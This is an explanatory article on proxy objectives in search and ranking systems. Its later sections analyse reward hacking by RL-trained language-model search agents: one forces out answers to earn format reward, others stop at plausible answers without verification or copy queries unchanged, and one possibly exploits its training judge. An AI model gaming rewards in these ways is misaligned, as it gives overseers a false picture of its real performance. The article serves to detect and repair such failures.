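# How retrieval and graph-ranking systems exploit proxy objectives, and how to detect it

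## How rankers and graph searchers come to exploit their objectives

Search engines, recommenders and question-answering systems use rankers, which score each candidate document, product or graph node for a given query and return those with the highest scores. Nobody can write relevance down as a formula, so engineers tune the score to something they can measure, such as clicks, assessors' labels, results on a public benchmark, or a weighted sum of several signals. Tuning improves the system on that measure but may not make it better at finding what people were looking for, because a document's length, its date or the number of links pointing to it can also raise the measure.

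### The components

BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, is still in everyday use. For each query word that occurs in a document it adds

$$w \cdot \frac{tf}{k_1\left((1-b) + b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right) + tf}$$

where $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs there, $dl$ the document's length, $avdl$ the average length in the collection and $w$ a weight that is larger for rare words. Repetition pays less and less. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence earns 45% of the maximum and ten earn 89%. The constant $b$, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, sets how strongly the formula marks down long documents, so even a ranker with no training has an assumption about length built in.

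An embedding-based retriever compares meanings rather than words. A neural network turns the query and each document, separately, into lists of numbers (the embeddings), and the score is the similarity of the two lists. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that this separation lets engineers compute all document embeddings in advance and search a large collection quickly. A reranker processes the query and one candidate together, which is more accurate but far too slow for a whole collection, so it usually reorders a list that a faster method has fetched. In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022), BM25 fetched 1,000 passages per query, and reordering them with a reranker built on the language model BERT raised the quality score nDCG@10, defined below, from 49.59 to 69.33.

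Other systems search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, doctoral advisor, Gabriel Lippmann). A node's degree is its number of edges, and a graph hub is a node with very high degree. Link prediction scores pairs of nodes by how likely it is that an edge between them is missing. A good link predictor ranks the École Normale Supérieure near the top of the candidates for where Lippmann studied, even if the graph lacks that triple. An agent that walks the graph starts at an entity in the question, follows one outgoing edge at a time and returns the node where it stops as the answer. *Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Which university did Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attend?", which takes two steps, from Curie to Lippmann and from Lippmann to the École Normale.

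### Personalised PageRank

Similarity search handles such questions badly. It takes only one step along a graph of similar items, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) points out, and a passage about Lippmann's schooling may not resemble a question about Curie at all. PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, follows a random walker from node to node and scores each node by how often the walker visits it in the long run. The personalised version keeps sending the walker back to nodes connected with the query. Lau and colleagues write one update as

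$$v^{(k+1)} = (1-d)\,e_s + d\,v^{(k)}\,T$$

Here $v$ is the walker's probability of being at each node, $e_s$ is the distribution of restarts over the query's nodes, and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from each node to its neighbours. The damping factor $d$ is the probability of following an edge instead of jumping back to one of the query's nodes. Repeating the update until $v$ converges gives the scores.

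An invented example shows how much edge weights can affect scores. Suppose the walker restarts only at Marie Curie, with $d = 0.5$. The Curie node has edges to Radioactivity, with weight 3, and Lippmann, with weight 1. The Lippmann node has two equal edges, one of them to the École Normale, which is the answer. If the walker moves only forwards, Radioactivity receives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of the Curie node's score and Lippmann receives 0.125. The École Normale receives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.031, so its score is one-twelfth that of Radioactivity, which is irrelevant.

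Lau and colleagues describe this drift in systems whose edge weights stay fixed from query to query, where hubs such as "Nobel Prize" and "French" receive much of the probability. The usual metric is recall, the share of relevant documents that the system found, and it can hide the damage. Recall looks respectable when the system finds the passage about Curie but misses the one about Lippmann, even though the question then can't be answered. To correct the drift, they have a language model reweight edges for each query. They also count the queries for which the system found every supporting document.

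*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete system builds a graph from text and sets up the walk. The system is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved passages. A language model first extracts triples from every passage. The heads and tails of the triples become nodes, and edges connect near-synonyms. Each passage also becomes a node, linked to the phrases it contains. When a query arrives, an embedding model finds the closest triples, a language model removes irrelevant ones, and phrases from the remaining triples become restart nodes. All passages become restart nodes too, with probabilities that depend on their similarity to the query and on a weight the designers choose. *Read the Route* (2026) still uses this method, but resets both the restart nodes and the edge weights over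 several rounds of reading, then blends the walk's score with plain embedding similarity.

### Three metrics

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 0.25 if that result is in fourth place. nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives credit for every relevant result, divides each credit by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. If the only relevant document is in third place, the score is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$. nDCG@10 counts only the top ten positions, and papers often multiply the result by 100.

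AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) uses that baseline to detect a signal of relevance in document embeddings without a query.

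All of these measure agreement with labels, so a document ranked first because it is recent scores the same as one ranked first because it answers the question.

### Target, proxy and composite objective

The target is what the designers want from the system, such as documents that answer the question. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity they tune the system to optimise instead. A composite objective is a proxy made of several terms, usually a weighted sum. Search has used composites for decades. For example, some web rankers add the logarithm of a page's PageRank to its BM25 score, and according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* a commercial engine can combine hundreds of features, including inbound links and clicks. Some training methods optimise nDCG directly, so the metric used to evaluate rankings is also the training objective.

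In an invented example, a system ranks documents by the composite score 0.6 × text match + 0.25 × recency + 0.15 × scaled degree, where each signal is between 0 and 1. Document A answers the question, while document B is new and has many links but doesn't answer it.

| Term | Weight | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Recency | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Scaled degree | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
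| Score | | 0.545 | 0.72 |

B ranks above A, which is the wrong order. A's lead in text match is worth 0.12 points, while B's leads in recency and degree are worth 0.175 and 0.12. The recency lead alone would be enough to put B first, and the degree lead alone would produce an exact tie. Text match has more than half of the weight, but these two documents differ much less in text match than in the other terms. The wrong order arises without any training or tampering.

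Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists several ways a proxy can differ from true value: it can leave features out, weight them wrongly, or track a different quantity that only correlates with true value. The invented score differs in all these ways because it has no term for accuracy, its weights are guesses, and recency and degree at best correlate with true value.

Maximising such a proxy does not always do harm. In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximising the proxy always leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Similarly, a crude score could improve a poor search engine but damage a good one, which is a reason to compare any new ranker with the one it would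 replace.

### Shortcuts, reward hacking and manipulation

Writers often conflate three ways a proxy can lead to bad results. One is shortcut learning, in which the training data contains the misleading cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it passed the ordinary test, where the pattern still held, but could only guess once the shapes moved. A retriever whose training labels mostly favour long documents can learn to rely on length in the same way, and a random split into training and test data will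 not reveal the problem.

Reward hacking can arise without such a pattern in the data set. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is trained by trial and error, and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. This can produce behaviour that no designer anticipated. For example, a graph-walking agent may stop at a hub because stopping there yields more reward than continuing to search. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) cites recommender systems as a real case in which hand-designed rewards have made things worse for users.

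Outsiders who want traffic or sales manipulate a ranker by shaping documents and links to score higher. The ranker itself may not have changed since it passed its tests.

Shortcut learning, reward hacking and manipulation overlap. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a matter of shortcuts in the reward function, and manipulators often succeed by supplying a cue that the ranker has already learned as a shortcut. The terms are still worth separating because each problem requires different tests. Engineers can detect shortcuts by testing on data that breaks the link between cue and label. To catch reward hacking, they have to track the proxy and the target together throughout training. For manipulation, they need to test with adversarial documents before release and monitor the system afterwards.

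### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in economic policy in 1975. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional variant arises from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. The passage with the best match score out of a million is probably relevant, but the scorer has probably overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount each score for its unreliability. Both points apply to rankers. The discount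 doesn't change the order when all scores are equally noisy, but it helps when the noise differs, for instance between an item with three clicks and one with three thousand.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer articles may answer more questions, but the longest files in a collection are often logs and word lists, and a ranker that learned "longer is better" from articles will put those on top. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly.

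Causal effects come from the designers' own intervention. Suppose that recently edited pages on a company's internal site tend to be accurate, because people correct the pages they use. If the search team then runs a script that re-saves every page each night, every page will look recently edited, and the date will no longer help identify accurate pages. Adversarial effects come from people whose goals differ from the designers', such as sellers who buy links once they learn that inbound links raise a page's rank.

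The expected damage depends on how selective the system is, and rankers are very selective. Showing ten results out of a million documents means selecting the top 0.001%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied whether proxy and goal still correlate among the top-scoring candidates when the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavy tail, so that the scorer overrates a few items enormously, the correlation can turn negative, and further optimisation then does harm. By their rule of thumb for heavy tails, a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates justifies selecting no more finely than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Errors in real rankers are unlikely to be independent of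 relevance, so these figures are illustrations rather than limits to apply. They suggest that a high average correlation on a validation set is weak evidence about the quality of the first page of results.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem an exact form. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

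$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The system can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, for example by returning document B instead of document A.

In their example, a robot cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it may tie two outcomes that differ in true reward but never ranks them in reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0), though the true reward is lower (1 to 2). Roughly, leaving things out of a proxy is safe if together they matter no more than any single thing kept in. A search score with no term for accuracy falls far short of that standard.

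Skalse and colleagues proved that no useful simplified proxy is unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that one can nudge the action probabilities a little in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant and so useless. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions do not point the same way, there is a direction in which one rises while the other falls, and an open set leaves room to move in it. Considering only policies that come close to the proxy's maximum does not help, because they also contain an open set.

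The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A graph-walking agent that samples its next edge fits this description well. A ranker fits if the query is the state and the returned list is the action. The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, such as a shortlist of a dozen fixed configurations or all rankers that never randomise. For these sets, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied. This helps little in practice, because the result does not show that clicks or nDCG is such a proxy, and the proof constructs one from the true reward, which no search team has.

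So a team that trains a policy freely cannot certify a simplified proxy in advance. But Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every misordered pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would come near. A later, less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to something a team can test. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a search team, the natural reference policy is the ranker already in service.

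### The order of the checks

The remaining task is measurement, which starts with the objective. An auditor looks for the term of a composite objective that is easiest to raise, then checks whether the clicks or language-model judgments behind the labels reward anything besides relevance. The auditor next tests the trained ranker by running it without a query and by comparing its scores for documents that differ in a single cue. For graphs, the auditor compares a link predictor with a baseline that uses only node degree, and inspects the paths an agent took to its answers. The held-out audit, adversarial probes and release decision follow because they concern the whole system.

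One reason to begin with the objective is that it is easy to check. Anyone with the formula and a table of documents can discover that B outranks A without running a model. Retraining on the same score also brings back any fault in the objective, and a stronger optimiser may well make it worse. Finally, the results of model tests are hard to interpret until someone has read the objective. If the score rewards recency, a ranker that favours new documents has learned its task correctly, and an engineer who searches the network or the training data for the fault will not find it there.

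## Finding the easiest term in a composite reward

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, opens pages and writes an answer from what it finds. A query rewriter only rephrases the user's query before a retriever processes it. Engineers train both with reinforcement learning. The reward for agents is usually composite, with one term for the answer and others for its format, its citations or the number of searches.

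Training tends to raise whichever term is easiest to raise, which is often not the one the designers care about most. An auditor can look for that term before training starts by listing the terms, working out the easiest behaviour that earns each one, writing a few examples of that behaviour by hand, and scoring them with the real reward code. During training, the auditor needs to log each term separately, because the total can rise while the main term stays the same.

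### A reward with four terms

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, published a reward in enough detail to take apart. Their agent writes long research reports, which have no single right answer. A language-model judge therefore scores each report against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and three further terms cover format, citations and searching:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

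Each term lies between 0 and 1. The last column below gives an interpretation of the formulas, not observed agent behavior.

| Term | Weight | What earns full marks | Cheapest behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.5 | The judge finds every criterion fully met | Announcing a comparison or a check instead of making it |
| Format | 0.2 | Marked-up answer, a block of reasoning, at least one citation and one tool call | One of each, around any text at all |
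| Citation | 0.2 | Cited passages support the claims; at least six different sources, evenly spread | Copying sentences from the search results and citing them |
| Search | 0.1 | Six tool calls | Six calls, whatever they return |

The rubric term is the hardest to game, because the judge is instructed not to give credit for merely mentioning a topic. The other three terms together are worth as much as the rubric. An agent that makes six searches, copies six sentences on the topic from the results, cites each correctly and spaces them evenly in a well-formed answer earns 0.5 from those three terms alone. If the copied sentences also meet a third of the rubric, the total is 0.67. An agent that makes one search and writes a report that meets every rubric criterion but cites nothing earns about 0.68.

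The format term also rewards a citation without checking that the source exists. This reward is only 0.04, and the citation term does check that each cited label matches a retrieved passage. But if an engineer later switches off the citation term, perhaps to reduce calls to the judge, the format term will still reward citations without that check.

Zhu and colleagues' results give no sign that their agent ended up stringing quotations together. Its average on three outside benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 68.3 during reinforcement learning. Training for more than about one pass over the 9,000 questions sometimes lowered the scores. Either a Goodhart effect or overfitting would produce this pattern, but overfitting is more likely because doubling the number of questions allowed longer training and an average of 69.4. Logging the four reward terms would help distinguish the two.

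### How GRPO magnifies a small term

A weight of 0.1 or 0.2 looks too small to matter. Whether it does depends on the training algorithm, and all the systems discussed here use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, eight in the case of the search agents. GRPO converts the reward $R_i$ of each answer into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

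The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns another 0.2, and all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. Four are well formatted and earn 0.2, while the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Four right and four wrong answers, all formatted alike, would produce the same advantages, so the algorithm pushes towards formatting as hard as it would push towards correctness. Cutting the format reward to 0.002 does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up.

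Such groups are common when the questions are hard. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time, compared with about 6% of the time if each has a 30% chance.

Now suppose the designers reward format only when the answer is correct, which is called gating. All eight answers score 0, so none differs from the mean. The model gets no update from that question, but it is no longer rewarded for formatting a wrong answer correctly.

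To find out which term drives the updates in a real run, an engineer can split the variance of the reward within each group. If term $k$ has weight $w_k$ and score $r_k$, its share is

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,\text{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

and the shares add up to 1. In the all-wrong group the format term's share is 100%. If one of the four well-formatted answers had been right, it would have been 16%. So the same term, with the same weight, can dominate one update and hardly affect the next.

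The calculation also works for the four-term reward above. Suppose that early in training, eight reports are all similarly weak, so their rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, while their format scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two are uncorrelated and the other terms don't vary, format accounts for 86% of the reward's variance despite having less than half the rubric's weight. This share is worth logging, along with the average of each term and the proportion of groups in which the main term doesn't vary.

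*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in an agent that searches the web to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese. The first reward added a format score to a correctness score. During training, the format score climbed steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend, even though format made up only a small part of the reward. The agent learned to force out an answer, right or wrong, before it ran out of room, because a finished answer earned the format reward.

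They replaced the sum with a gated reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{correct and well formatted} \\ 0.8 & \text{correct but badly formatted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both scores then rose together. The evidence is a plot of training scores, with no benchmark result for the ungated version, so it is unclear how much the ungated reward hurt performance. Most of the finished agent's improvement came from supervised training on example searches, which raised its score on the team's own medical benchmark from 40.71 to 52.21. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward added another 3.5 points.

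### Does every small term do harm?

Results from an agent with a very similar mixture of terms suggest that reinforcement learning does not always exploit the weakest signal in a reward, contrary to Lin and colleagues' conclusion. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a research agent on rubric scores plus rewards for format, citations and searching, a design Zhu and colleagues later adapted. The format score reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that, as the variance calculation predicts, because a term on which every answer scores 1 has no variance and cannot affect the update. Rubric scores are also graded rather than all-or-nothing, so a group of eight reports is less likely to tie on the main term, which would let a minor term determine the update.

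Shao and colleagues split a training run at step 650, kept the citation reward in one branch, removed it from the other and compared the two at step 1,300. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. A gap of 0.6 between two single runs is too small to count as an improvement, but the citation reward clearly wasn't responsible for the agent's progress at that stage.

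Both branches of the ablation had already trained with a citation reward for 650 steps, so it does not show that the agent could have done without one from the start. In the main run, the team switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and the extra calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation quality had dropped. The ablation lasted only 650 steps, which was too short to reveal that decline. Anyone who drops a term should keep measuring the behaviour it used to reward, long after the benchmark average has settled.

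In the same project, an agent that skipped supervised training reached the highest training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks, which is a reason not to compare runs by total reward. Shao and colleagues suggested several possible causes but did not establish which was responsible. One possibility is that the agent exploited the judge used in training, which was a different model from the benchmark judges.

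### Rewards with a single term

With every auxiliary term removed from its reward, a question-answering agent receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent can still exploit this outcome-only reward by reaching right answers without good grounds for them. A hard search question may describe its answer through ten linked clues, and an agent that finds a candidate matching the last two or three will often be correct without checking the rest.

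Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found signs of this in agents of two sizes, tested on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions with short answers. During training, the agents could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question. At that limit, outcome-only training raised the larger agent's accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%. At 128,000 tokens, the same training lowered its accuracy from 20.5% to 18.9%. The trained agent gained less from the higher limit, which is consistent with a habit of stopping once it finds a plausible answer.

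The evidence counts are consistent with this. On questions that all the compared agents solved, the larger agent cited 3.8 pages per answer before outcome-only training and 3.5 after it. Out of about ten clues, the number it had both supported and linked to its answer fell from 4.5 to 4.0. These drops are modest, but the outcome reward could not reflect them because the agent still answered correctly.

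Their remedy, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), splits each question into single factual statements about entities the agent has to identify. A statement counts only if the final response names those entities, the cited pages support the statement, and the statement connects to the answer through other supported statements. The last condition is a graph search: entities and statements are nodes, an edge joins each statement to the entities in it, and a statement earns credit if a path leads from it to the answer. The rubric score is the fraction of statements that pass. The full reward is gated:

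$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$$

where $\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$ is the answer's rubric score divided by the best rubric score in its group. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well documented it is.

Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the reward and retrained the smaller agent. The scores below are the percentages of questions it answered correctly on four benchmarks, with 128,000 tokens available.

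| Training of the smaller agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome-only reward | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Rubric reward for correct answers | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Same, without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Rubric reward for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

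The bottom row is the best evidence for gating in these studies. Without the gate, the agent trained on the rubric reward performed worse on every benchmark than it had before reinforcement learning.

A single reward term can also be too easy to satisfy by leaving the input unchanged. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trained query rewriters whose reward was the nDCG@10 of the results that the rewritten query retrieved. When they reproduced earlier methods, the rewriters learned to copy the user's query word for word. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one document, the original queries scored 0.663, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637, so GRPO would tend to favour copying.

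Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable. If the reference policy is to leave queries unchanged, copying them does no harm because users get the same results, but training and running a rewriter that rewrites nothing is wasteful. The reward may also have overstated the value of the original wording. Wang and colleagues point out that many retrievers have been trained on these same benchmarks and perform worse after small changes in phrasing. Rewriting might help more on queries a retriever hasn't seen than it did in their experiments.

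They changed the instructions, which in earlier work had told the model to keep a query unchanged if it found nothing better, and added a penalty for exact copies. They tested the two changes in turn on HotpotQA:

| Version | nDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep good queries unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction to explore | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Instruction to explore, plus penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

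Nearly all the benefit came from the new instructions. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies and slightly lowered the score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to queries that were already as good as they could be, but it is too small to interpret with confidence. Another of their reward variants subtracts a common baseline from all the rewards in a batch. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so if the batch and group coincide, the baseline cancels out and the variant should differ from the plain reward only by chance. The two scored 0.692 and 0.689, a difference about as large as the drop seen with the penalty.

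### Repairs and the exploits they invite

Gating is the best-supported fix, and it suits any task with a checkable answer. It prevents a wrong answer from earning a positive advantage through good formatting or citations. Suppose that, without gating, six of the eight answers in a group exceed the length limit and earn 0, one is correct and earns 1, and one is wrong but earns 0.3 for its citations. The wrong answer's reward is above the group mean of 0.16, so the update reinforces it.

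Gating makes the whole reward depend on the test of correctness. The gated medical reward gives at least 0.8 to a right answer even if the model guessed it, recalled it from memory or used only two clues out of ten. Lin and colleagues counter this by reworking the training questions until a strong model can no longer answer them without searching. Gating also moves the magnification of small terms to groups in which every answer is right. If four of eight correct answers score 1.0 and the other four score 0.8 because of their format, the advantages are again +1 and −1. This is harmless when the second term is format, but when it is a rubric score, the judge alone determines those updates.

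Even with gating, a second term with too much weight can distract the agent. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the smaller agent's score on GAIA fell from 50.2 to 42.4, even though the rubric still counted only for correct answers. Gating is also harder for research reports, which have no right answer to gate on. Designers could reward citations and format only above some rubric score, but the judge's score would then determine both the gate and the main term.

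A penalty can be computed without reference answers, but it covers only the behaviour that someone thought to describe. The copying penalty applies only when the rewritten query is identical to the original, so adding a comma avoids it. For the same reason, a change rate of 99.8% is weak evidence that the rewriter does anything useful. An auditor should count how many rewrites change which documents are retrieved. Another variant in Wang and colleagues' work has the rewriter report the strategy it used, out of five, and gives more credit to strategies that do well. The reward doesn't check whether the report is accurate, so the easiest way to earn credit is to report the most successful strategy every time.

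Shao and colleagues use a language model to write penalties automatically. At each step the model compares the eight reports on a question and adds criteria to the rubric, including negative ones for bad habits such as copying retrieved text to raise citation scores. In a small test on a single question, some reports contained irrelevant Python code. The new criteria penalised the code, and it became rarer. The system saves money by discarding any added criterion on which all eight reports score the same, so it drops the criterion against a bad habit once all eight share it. Keeping the criterion wouldn't help, because a penalty that every answer incurs has no effect in GRPO, so the method has to catch an exploit while some answers are still free of it.

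Dropping a term removes the incentive to exploit it and reduces the compute needed for training. But the behavior it rewarded can then deteriorate, as the citations did after step 650, and another term may reward only a superficial version of it. While the citation reward was off in that run, the format reward still rewarded the presence of a single citation without checking where it pointed. Dropping every term except the outcome reward brings back the shortcuts that CaRR was designed to prevent.

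The remaining option is to make the judge stricter, as CaRR does with its connection check, so that easy shortcuts stop earning credit. Without that check, the agent learned to name entities that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to its answer, and accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. A judge that reads cited pages also gives the agent a reason to cite as many pages as possible, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 links per answer.

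Zhu and colleagues tested strictness directly by replacing three to five facts with plausible errors in each of 750 reports by their own trained agent, then having a judge score both versions. The judge failed to prefer the original in 46 cases when the rubrics were built from retrieved evidence, and in 99 when they were written from the query and a preliminary search. The same test could easily be extended to other kinds of damage, such as padding, copied passages or empty claims to have compared the sources.

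A stricter judge is still a proxy, and the agent trains against it for thousands of answers. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found that it identified entities correctly 97.7% of the time and judged statements correctly 95.1% of the time. But the ten searches they checked came from the agent before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet had a chance to find the judge's weak points. The hand check should be repeated on answers from the end of training, where the judge's accuracy matters, with extra attention to the answers it scored highest.

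## Checking clicks and engagement as training labels

Most search engines and recommenders have far more clicks than labels from human assessors, so they learn largely from what users do. A click means someone noticed a result and chose to open it, and relevance is only one possible reason. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists three others: the result's position, the items around it, and users' trust that the engine puts the best results first. A reply on a social network is even harder to interpret, because people reply to posts they dislike as well as posts they enjoy.

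### Position and the old ranking

Users mostly click results near the top. If the current ranker favours recent documents, those documents get most of the clicks, and a new model trained on the click log can learn that recent documents are relevant. It will then reproduce the old ranking. As with other shortcuts, held-out data from the same log won't reveal the problem.

The usual correction in industry is a two-tower model, which consists of two networks. The relevance tower receives features of the query and document. The bias tower receives the position, and sometimes the device or the height of the result on the screen. Together they predict the probability of a click on document $d$ at rank $k$ for query $q$:

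$$P(C=1 \mid q,d,k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the effect of the rank and $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the document's relevance. Both are on a log-odds scale, so a rank effect of −0.69 halves the odds of a click. Engineers train the towers together but use only the relevance tower to rank results, hoping the bias tower has captured the effect of position.

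This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a ranker always shows document A first and document B second for some query, and users click A 25% of the time and B 20% of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\gamma_A$ | $\gamma_B$ | Predicted clicks on A, B | Better document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position has no effect | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.39 | 25%, 20% | A |
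| Second place halves the odds | 0 | −0.69 | −1.10 | −0.69 | 25%, 20% | B |

B is better than the document ranked above it if second place cuts the odds of a click by more than a quarter. The engineers could not find out whether it does from another million sessions with the same ordering, but they could by showing B first to some users. If 33% of those users click it, the odds have doubled from 1:4 to 1:2, which means that second place halves the odds and B is the better document.

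A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the click probabilities. To check this, an engineer can draw a graph whose nodes are the ranks, with an edge between two ranks if at least one query-document pair has appeared at both. If the graph is connected, the parameters are identifiable once the engineer fixes $\theta_1$ at zero. The graph can be connected even if most documents never change rank. However, swapping documents only between ranks 1 and 2, and between ranks 3 and 4, leaves the graph disconnected, so the gap between the parameters for the top two ranks and those for the next two is unknown.

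Hager and colleagues proved that similar documents can substitute for swaps. Relevance towers normally compute $\gamma$ from features, so a document at rank 5 can help identify the position effect if one with nearly the same features appears at rank 1. This works only approximately, and only if the tower gives similar scores to similar inputs. Overlap also becomes rarer as engineers add features. If the bias tower distinguishes five positions, three content types and two device types, the data must connect 30 combinations.

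### Strong logging policies

The ranker that produced a click log is called the logging policy. Earlier studies found that two-tower models got worse as the logging policy got better, a problem for any company that keeps improving its search. Hager and colleagues investigated this with simulated users and real query-document features from Bing. They set the position effects themselves, so they could compare the model's estimates with the true values.

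The strength of the logging policy made no difference if the model could represent the users' behaviour and its parameters were identifiable. Towers that used features recovered the position effects even from rankings that never varied, but a model with a separate parameter for each query-document pair needed documents to swap positions, as in the example above.

Models that could not represent the behaviour did worse. The experiments covered a linear tower fitted to non-linear relevance, a tower that received only 100 of the 136 features available to the logging policy, and a logging policy that sorted documents by expert labels, which the features cannot fully predict. In each case, the errors in the estimated position effects grew as the rankings became less random. Training pushes the average prediction error at each rank towards zero, so if the model underrates documents that the logging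 policy usually ranks first, the bias tower compensates by overestimating the effect of first place.

A policy that put the worst documents first distorted the estimates just as strongly, so the cause is systematic placement rather than good ranking. Earlier studies had also sorted by expert labels to simulate a strong ranker. When Hager and colleagues used a trained network instead, most of the damage disappeared. A good production ranker therefore seems less dangerous than those studies implied, provided the new model has the information the production ranker used. A forgotten business rule that promoted products in stock could still distort the estimates if the new model has no stock data.

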